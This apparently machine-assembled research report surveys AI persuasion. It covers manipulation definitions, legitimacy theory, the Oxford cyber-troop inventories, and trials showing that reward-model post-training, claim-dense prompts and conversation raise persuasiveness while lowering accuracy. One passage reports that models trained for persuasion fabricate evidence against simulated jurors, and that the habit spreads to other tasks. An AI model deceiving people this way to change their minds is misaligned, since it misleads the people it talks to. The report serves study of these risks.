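# How AI Persuasion and Manipulation Spread and Become Accepted Practice

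## Persuasion, manipulation, and how a technique becomes accepted practice

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Persuasion is a neutral term here and covers both a chatbot that helps a smoker quit and one that talks a lonely person out of their savings. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to produce text from very large bodies of text and can hold a conversation. Such conversations change opinions in experiments, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, is sceptical for now that they change many opinions elsewhere. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign first has to get people's attention.

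Developers first train a language model on general text, then train it further to shape how it behaves, for example so that it answers politely, declines some requests or argues more persuasively. This second stage is called post-training, and who can do it depends on how the developer releases the model. Some companies keep a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so they can set rules and cut off customers who break them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, retrain the model and run it, and the developer cannot supervise the result. An AI agent is a model that operates other software to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, it could open a social media account, post on it, read the replies and choose what to post next.

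Advertisers, preachers and politicians persuaded people long before conversational AI existed. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, gives three reasons to think conversational AI changes the risk. A model can adjust its approach to each of the user's replies. Long conversations let influence build up in steps too small for the user to notice. No one reads more than a small fraction of the exchanges.

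### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through threats or incentives that a person cannot resist. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist. Its two forms differ in method.

Their definitions apply to a model's outputs. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to have the same effect by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts (such as the tendency to fear a loss more than one values an equal gain) or by misrepresenting information, and if it is also likely to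 degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything, so people can apply them without settling whether a model can have intentions.

Under this scheme, deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. But someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a favour may manipulate the friend without saying anything false.

The distinction matters morally because El-Sayed and colleagues consider the process of manipulation harmful in itself, whatever the outcome. In their view, the manipulator bypasses a person's judgement and so fails to respect their autonomy. Rational persuasion does not cause this harm, though it can still end badly. In their example, good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

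They also concede that the line is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite solid research on exercise and, in the same session, shame a client about their body. We can classify a single tactic with more confidence than a whole conversation. Scholars also define the terms differently. Some count even threats as persuasion, while others reserve the word for appeals to reason. Simon uses a narrower definition, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation skips that step by deceiving them. The broader usage suits the experimental evidence better, since measuring how far an opinion moved in a trial does not by itself show which tactics moved it.

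### A truthful but one-sided chatbot

Suppose a political party puts a chatbot on its website, under its own name, to talk to voters. Everything the chatbot says is true, but it leaves out whatever helps the other side. A voter who asks about jobs hears about the year unemployment fell but not about the following year, when it rose.

On Simon's definition this looks like persuasion, because the voter can check each reason and reject it. But no one can check a reason that the chatbot withheld. The answer is less clear under El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme. The chatbot supplies relevant facts, as a rational persuader does, but their catalogue of persuasive mechanisms also includes cherry-picking, which they file under changes to a person's "choice environment" alongside sales tricks such as the decoy offer. Whether this is manipulation then depends on whether the omissions are likely to degrade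 the voter's decision. They probably won't if the voter will hear the other party's case on the evening news, but the same omissions quite possibly will if the voter consults only the chatbot.

Other definitions that El-Sayed and colleagues cite use different criteria. Susser and co-authors define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The party's name on the page makes its influence less covert, though the selection of facts stays hidden. Klenk, another philosopher, denies that manipulation has to be covert. Park and co-authors define AI deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A party pursues votes, so if the omissions leave voters with a false picture of the economy, the chatbot has arguably deceived them even though its sentences are true.

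Google DeepMind's more recent wording doesn't cover the case. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which introduces the company's manipulation studies, describes beneficial persuasion as using facts to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. The chatbot fits neither description because it serves the party's interest and tricks nobody into a plainly harmful choice. A good deal of ordinary politics and advertising falls into the same gap. Legal drafting can leave a wider gap. The ban that the European Commission proposed covered manipulative techniques only where significant harm results or is likely.

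These disagreements are about whether omission can mislead as a falsehood does, and whether a judgement about the method should depend on the interests of the person being persuaded. Researchers who count "manipulative" messages have already answered both questions, whether or not they say so. King also separates efficacy, whether the AI succeeds in changing minds, from propensity, how often it uses manipulative tactics. A model can score high on one and low on the other.

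If the chatbot made the same true statements through two hundred accounts posing as undecided neighbours, the party would be running an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. It would be one whether or not the statements were accurate, because the accounts conceal their source. El-Sayed and colleagues would also call this deceptive, since they list misrepresentation of identity as a means of deception.

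### How a practice spreads and how it comes to look normal

Two bodies of theory, both much older than chatbots, distinguish how common a persuasion technique is from how acceptable people find it, since a technique can be common but widely despised, or rare but respectable.

Everett Rogers set out the theory of diffusion in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983, first published in 1962). Diffusion is the communication of an innovation through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. According to the textbook chapter *Diffusion of Innovation*, people more readily adopt what they can try before committing themselves and what they see others use successfully, and Rogers thought personal contact mattered more to adoption than the mass media. Persuasive chatbots are easy to try, since a campaign can test one on a few hundred volunteers, but their success is hard to see because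 a voter who changes their mind leaves little for a rival campaign to observe. The rival must rely on what vendors and consultants say about their own products, so adoption could easily run ahead of the evidence or lag behind it.

Researchers who study legitimacy mostly start from a 1995 article by the sociologist Mark Suchman, who described it as a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. Suchman later advised dropping "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation. His article distinguished pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. Reinecke and Bommel explain in *Moral multiplexity* that pragmatic legitimacy comes from a self-interested audience looking for a favourable exchange, and cognitive legitimacy from assumptions that people hardly know they hold. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that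 the practice is right.

A persuasive chatbot could acquire any of these kinds of legitimacy without the others. A campaign manager who believes that it wins votes grants it pragmatic legitimacy. An ethics board that examines it and finds it honest grants it moral legitimacy. It has cognitive legitimacy once staff set one up for each election as they would a website, without anyone thinking to question it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, illustrates cognitive legitimacy with the old office saying that no one ever lost their job by buying IBM, since only the choice of another supplier needed defending.

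The same review sorts organisations into four conditions: accepted (nobody questions their legitimacy), proper (somebody questioned it and was satisfied), debated and illegitimate. Deephouse and colleagues expect the debated condition to be unstable, because people prefer to settle on a verdict. They also stress that verdicts come from many sources, including regulators, professions, the media and public opinion, which may disagree. These verdicts affect what people do. For example, many people who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds.

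Legitimacy is also one reason organisations copy one another. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited* (first published in 1983), named three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike: coercive, mimetic and normative. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, explain each one. Coercive pressure comes from a state or another powerful body, such as a large customer that buys only from suppliers with a certain certificate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations that do not know what works to imitate peers that seem successful. Normative pressure comes largely from the professions, whose members learn the same ideas of good practice and carry them from one employer to the next.

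All three can push towards AI persuasion or away from it. A party may buy a chatbot because its rival has one, and a professional association may teach its members that no decent consultant would sell one. Because success is hard to observe in AI persuasion, imitation is likely to matter more than it would for a tool with clear results.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson caution that organisations often decouple, meaning that they adopt a rule on paper to satisfy outsiders and carry on as before. Organisations that do this have good reason to avoid inspection. A company's published ban on manipulative uses of its model is therefore better evidence of what the company thinks outsiders expect than of what customers do with the model. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also found it difficult to say how well three decades of research supports the claim that organisations converge, partly because researchers measure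 similarity differently. In one set of British public bodies, Ashworth and co-authors found strong convergence when they measured compliance with outside pressure, and much less when they measured whether the bodies had settled on a common practice. The three pressures are therefore useful for sorting evidence but a poor basis for forecasts.

### The Oxford inventories, 2017 to 2020

The best-documented precedent is the spread of organised manipulation on social media. From 2017 to 2020, University of Oxford researchers published a yearly inventory of "cyber troops", their term for government, military or party teams whose job is to manipulate public opinion online. *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2017) found such teams in 28 countries. The 2020 edition, *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021), found them in 81.

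| Inventory | Countries with cyber troop activity | Countries where private firms ran campaigns for political actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28 | 9 |
| 2018 | 48 | 21 |
| 2019 | 70 | 25 |
| 2020 | 81 | 48 |

At first glance, this looks like a textbook diffusion curve, with an industry growing alongside it. The researchers also identified part of the mechanism. In 2017 they described a shift from military units that experimented with social media to communication firms working on government contracts. A year later, *Challenging Truth and Trust* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2018) attributed much of the growth to parties that spread disinformation during elections and to government agencies that built their own propaganda campaigns because they felt threatened by foreign interference. That is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by imitation, with an element of self-defence.

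The method limits what can be concluded from the totals. Each year the team searched news reports by keyword, discarded the less credible ones, added think-tank and academic studies, and asked country experts to check the results. The 2017 edition used 83 news articles and only English-language sources. The 2018 edition used sources in ten languages and also gave the year of the first report of activity in each country. Of the 20 countries added in 2018, 13 had a first report from 2016 or earlier, before the first inventory appeared; Nigeria's dates from 2007 and Malaysia's from 2008. The rise from 28 to 48 countries therefore reflects more thorough searching more than it reflects the spread of the practice.

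Countries also stay on the list once they are added. Every country in the 2017 inventory is in the 2018 one, and every country in the 2018 inventory is in the 2020 one. The 2020 tables of techniques cover the years since 2010, so a government that tried the practice once and gave it up would probably still count. The inventories also can't show what share of the world's governments abstain. According to the University of Oxford's *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (2021), the press release for the last edition, the team found campaigns in each of the 81 countries it surveyed, which suggests that the list holds only positive cases.

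Counting countries also hides differences in scale. Venezuela, where leaked documents described brigades of 500 people who could run as many as 11,500 accounts between them, counts the same as a country whose small teams work only at election time. Some of the activity in the inventories is not manipulation in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense. The 2017 edition covers openly marked government accounts, of which Israel had more than 350, and Czech officials who posted fact-checks. The scope also changed in 2020, when the team began to count state-funded media among government agencies.

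The private-firm column is probably more informative, because it shows that clients were paying for these services, not just that the practice was common. Bradshaw and colleagues identified more than 65 firms offering them since 2018 and almost 60 million US dollars in contracts since 2009, though they suspected the true sum was much higher. Better detection also inflates this series, because some of the evidence came from platforms' announcements of accounts they had removed.

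These numbers don't measure effects on people's opinions or the legitimacy of the practice. The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. In 2015 the British Army openly announced its 77th Brigade, a unit for influencing behaviour through social media and other means. Most cyber troops operated covertly, and Facebook and Twitter removed more than 317,000 of their accounts and pages between January 2019 and November 2020. The practice had spread to at least 81 countries while the platforms it depended on still treated it as abuse.

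Artificial intelligence had little part in it yet, and people still carried on the conversations themselves. In the 2020 inventory, the team found automated accounts in 57 countries and accounts run by people in 79. Deepfakes, which are realistic images or video fabricated with AI, were rare and appeared mostly as profile pictures for fake accounts.

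## What makes a language model persuasive

The teams in the Oxford inventories had to pay people to hold conversations with strangers online, but a language model can hold them instead. Who can get a persuasive model depends largely on what makes a model persuasive. If it were mainly size, a handful of companies would control persuasive models, because only they can afford to train the largest ones, whereas almost anyone could have one if a well-written prompt were enough.

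### The levers study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes a language model persuasive. The researchers, mainly from British universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a language model, and then rated the statements again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and told each model which side to argue. Participants had to stay for only two exchanges to be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The persuasive effect is how much these participants' average opinion afterwards differed from that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

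The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal data, so they could estimate what each one adds.

| What changed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Model scale | Ten times the computation in training | 1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
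| Persuasion post-training, open-weight models | With a reward model instead of without | 2.3 |
| Persuasion post-training, commercial models | With a reward model instead of without | 0.6 |
| Prompt | Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | With data about the participant instead of without | 0.4 |

Models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such studies were smaller, and a small sample can easily miss a difference of three points.

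### Model size

A year earlier, size looked close to exhausted as a source of persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 Americans. The effect rose with the logarithm of the model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets:

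effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

By this formula, a model with 38 billion parameters moves readers by about 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 2.9 points, so doubling the effect would take 3.8 trillion parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, among the strongest commercial models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

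The larger models' advantage seemed to come from basic competence. Once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued the assigned side, model size no longer reliably predicted persuasion. The best models already had the highest possible score on these criteria, so the researchers expected persuasiveness to level off soon, at least for single messages.

The levers study extended the work to conversations and found the same logarithmic relationship between training computation and persuasion. In its cleanest test, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-weight models identical conversational training, and a tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among commercial models the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so size may not have helped at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o of March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5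 for its GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, although outside estimates suggest both are considerably larger than GPT-4o.

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o matters most for the predicted ceiling. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, though the two are probably the same size. The curve predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computation. The difference came from something OpenAI changed in post-training, but outsiders can't see what it was.

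Research on more recent models has not separated the effect of general capability from that of post-training. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and attributes the models' growing persuasiveness to gains in general capability. Its experiments can't really establish this, because companies change post-training along with everything else between releases. The persuasiveness ranking also doesn't follow capability closely. Grok 4, which had roughly doubled an earlier OpenAI model's score on a broad test of expert knowledge, was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments, while Anthropic's Claude models came first.

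### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed specifically at persuasion. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model, which scores another model's replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, partway through a conversation, how persuasive a reply would be. Its training data was 56,283 conversations and a measure of how far each participant's opinion had moved. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

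Imitation added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reward model added 2.3 points to open-weight models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure is that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The paper doesn't specify which comparison produced that number, but the Llama result comes closest. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts are so alike that choosing the best one makes little difference.

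In a press release about the study, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) say that developers can tune very small models to be "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". However, the small model matched the older GPT-4o, and the March 2025 version was still nearly three points ahead. The small model also relied on a large commercial model to vet every reply. In the successful condition, the researchers gave Llama itself no persuasion training and instead trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The experiment does not show whether a small open-weight reward model would have worked as well.

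Imitation did work in a smaller study. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments and showed its texts to Americans, with 835 participants across five conditions. These texts moved attitudes 0.30 standard deviations further than texts from an earlier stage of the same model. Further training on pairs of arguments, to favour whichever had moved readers more, produced no measurable gain (0.03).

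The two studies disagree about both methods, perhaps partly because Dalmiere and colleagues tested written texts rather than conversations. Their GPT-4 texts persuaded people no more than a neutral text did. This result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments and suggests that their set-up was not very sensitive, so the levers study deserves more weight here.

Developers can also train a model to persuade without human participants. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to a model with 3 billion parameters. Another language model played the listener, and the reward depended on how far that listener moved towards the target position. After training, the small model's gains were comparable to those of much larger models. Forty-five people reviewed the simulated listener's reactions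 and found them broadly reasonable. But the gains were measured on a simulated listener, and the same arguments may not persuade people.

### Prompts and claim density

A prompt is the written instruction that a model receives before a conversation starts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight, including storytelling, moral reframing (fitting the case to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing). The most effective prompt was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive, which is the 27% gain the paper reports for prompting. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction, although both have a good record among human campaigners.

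The researchers attribute the result to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasive effect. The correlation was 0.76, but the interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

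The link between the number of claims and persuasion was even stronger in trials that compared AI with expert human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 human and AI conditions. They can't say why more claims help. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

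Chen and colleagues, however, reused the exact wording of the information prompt in two experiments in 2025 and found no overall gain. In their second experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 20.4% of participants with a plain prompt and 11.0% with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 showed a similar but smaller drop in the first. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the information prompt, but by margins small enough to be noise. When the researchers had a model rate nearly 4,800 conversations for persuasive strategies, the use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how far opinions moved. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, was most strongly associated with opinion change. The opinion change may have come first, since a chatbot can more easily suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded. The 27% is best read as an average for models of early 2025, and anyone adopting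 the prompt for a newer model would have to test it again.

### Personalisation

Public worry about AI persuasion often centres on microtargeting, which is tailoring messages to what the sender knows about a person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and explanation into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with details such as age, education and party, and gave the same details to the reward model. Microtargeting added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method ever added more than one point.

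The best-known evidence for a larger benefit is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and co-authors (2025). Dalmiere and colleagues report its main result: among 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such data. That comparison changes both the persuader and the data, so it does not show what the data adds to a given model. Odds are also a different measure from points on a scale, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

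Other positive results have similar limits. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), the personalised chatbot also made up statistics, and the study's authors concede that they can't easily separate the two effects. Dalmiere and colleagues also cite four experiments by Matz and co-authors, with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's personalised messages did better than generic ones. These covered subjects such as exercise and charitable giving, on which people may hold weaker views than they do on politics. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals in two experiments. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. A campaign that misjudges its audience may therefore do better with one message for everyone.

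There is little research on personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly implemented it. The levers study, by far the largest test in political conversations, points to a real but small benefit. One plausible reason is that a chatbot learns a good deal about a person from their replies, so having data on them beforehand adds little. The experiment did not test using personal data to choose whom to contact, which is a separate use of targeting.

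### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any score above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. By that measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. Most changes that made a model more persuasive also lowered that share.

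| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open-weight models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate, Llama 3.1 405B | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The information prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy was 56% with the prompt and 70% with others in the second experiment, and 72% and 82% in the third. The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on their model, training and prompt. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially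 opposed. The chatbots in them made 22 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, or six or seven per conversation. The average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

The levers study suggests that persuasive models are less accurate because they make so many claims that they run short of true ones, not because falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Across conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra benefit once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found in later trials that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change. They also found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05)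 to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

Training that rewards a model mainly for persuading can make it both more persuasive and more likely to invent evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated courtroom based on records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small open-weight model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. A second model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. Against a sceptical juror who started at 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than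 six. The tendency to invent evidence carried over to settings outside the training, such as selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so the prosecutor could have improved without inventing anything. The reward did not distinguish between logic and fabrication. Simulated jurors may also be easier to fool than people. The levers study suggests that they are, since an attempt there to increase persuasion through fabrication failed.

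Some of the fabrications look like errors and others like deception. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. The models made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the prosecutor's speech than outside it, and they got worse at spotting a given fabrication as training went on. Teaching a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples to imitate and a penalty in the reward for misconduct. With these, the small models struck a balance between persuasion and honesty similar to that of two of OpenAI's 2026 models. Developers can therefore reduce the trade-off, but those who care only about persuasion have no reason to try.

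Accuracy is also an incomplete safeguard. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory using only accurate information. The restriction made the model considerably less persuasive, and in some conversations it ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. Belief in the conspiracies still rose somewhat, because a model can select suggestive facts and leave out their context. A fact-checker who scores claims one at a time, as in the levers study, would pass most of what such a model writes, as well as the claims of the truthful but one-sided party chatbot.

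### Who can build a persuasive model

Only a few companies can train the largest models or carry out the kind of post-training that separated the two versions of GPT-4o, but their customers can pay to use the resulting models. To use conversation and the information prompt, a customer needs only access to a commercial model and a paragraph of instructions. The developers' rules could prevent this, but in the seven-model experiments by Chen and colleagues, the commercial chatbots argued the assigned political side in all but one conversation.

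Persuasion post-training lies in between. It takes some engineering skill, a model to improve, and records that link conversations to changes in opinion, which are probably the hardest part to get. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations, or roughly 8,400 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate paid to ordinary human persuaders in the later expert trials, that time would cost about £100,000 before fees and engineering. A national party or a government contractor could easily afford this, but a lone activist could not. Covert operators have the most reason to prefer an open-weight model, but in the levers study the reward model used to improve such models still ran on OpenAI's service.

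Published estimates of what it costs to run a persuasive chatbot mostly reflect the cost of getting people to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The chatbot was a commercial Claude model with a carefully written prompt, so the figure excludes training costs. It also assumes that people who arrive through an online advert are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants, which favours the chatbot. Recruiting people was difficult, and an advert that reached 8,253 people produced only 73 conversations. *Tailored Truths* predicts that capable models will become cheaper to run, but that would do little to raise a response rate below 1%. Chen and colleagues concluded that campaigns could still scale up traditional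 persuasion much more easily.

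## How AI persuasion is measured, and how it compares with human experts

Most estimates of AI's persuasive effect in points come from randomised trials like those in the levers study. Researchers used the same design to compare AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers, so how far those results generalise depends on what the design can measure.

### The standard trial

Researchers usually recruit paid participants through a website such as Prolific. In the trials behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues asked each participant to rate three statements about a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, and took the average as that person's opinion. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group. The persuader, whether AI or human, argued for the proposal in a text chat of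 two to ten exchanges. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Everyone rated the statements again afterwards, and months later the researchers invited them back to rate them a third time.

The control group is there because people seldom give exactly the same answer twice, and ten minutes in a study can shift an answer by itself. Random assignment means that only chance can make the groups differ beforehand. To correct for chance differences, researchers adjust for the first rating:

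effect = (A₂ − C₂) − b × (A₁ − C₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the average ratings before and after the conversation among people who talked to a persuader, and C₁ and C₂ are the same averages in the control group. Researchers estimate b from the data. It is how much of a one-point difference in first ratings usually remains in the second. If the people who talked to a persuader go from 42 to 55, the control group goes from 40 to 41, and b is 0.9, the groups end 14 points apart. They started 2 points apart, and 1.8 of those points would have remained anyway, so the persuasive effect is 14 − 1.8 = 12.2 points.

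The model that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted also adjusts for the issue, for how many conversations a participant has already had, and for the repeated appearance of the same participants and persuaders. Its result is still an average, so an effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed sides.

The researchers preregistered each trial, publishing their analysis plan before collecting any data so that they could not choose a flattering analysis later. They also checked whether dropouts could have biased the comparison. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after meeting their partner, and in two of the four trials people who had met an AI were less likely to leave than those who had met a human. If the extra people who stayed were easy to persuade, the AI would look more persuasive than it was, but it kept its lead even under worst-case assumptions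 of this kind.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the four trials between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Three of the trials measured opinions, and in those the researchers prompted the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. A typical conversation in these three trials lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

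Earlier comparisons had mostly pitted AI against online workers. Hackenburg and colleagues started with 132 people from Prolific, then added three groups of more skilled persuaders. For the first, they held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people had 9,475 persuasive conversations, and hired roughly the best tenth. The second was 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals that every persuader would argue, and could pick ones that suited them. The third was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically had some 10,000 conversations with the public and earned £140 an hour for the trial. The best four in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

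| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

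The AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Skill and preparation helped people, since the debaters did nearly twice as well as ordinary workers, but the debaters closed less than half the gap between those workers and the AI.

The coaching was meant to close the rest of the gap. Debaters who returned for the second trial could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. The AI's 4.1-point lead in the table comes from the second trial alone. Measured the same way within the first trial, its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.

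Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each person. There were 318 estimates for 275 people, because each coached debater had one from before the coaching and one from after it. None matched the AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 4 points below that average. The method pulls each estimate towards the group average, because a person may do unusually well by chance in a few conversations. Without that correction, three estimates were significantly above the AI's average, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results among 318.

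The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI's advantage was largest with people who were less favourable at the start and with those who knew less about the issue.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first trial, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average. In the second trial, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much speed and length mattered by including a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to the length of a debater's.

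Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the sample already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of the sample and the intended average is 51, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

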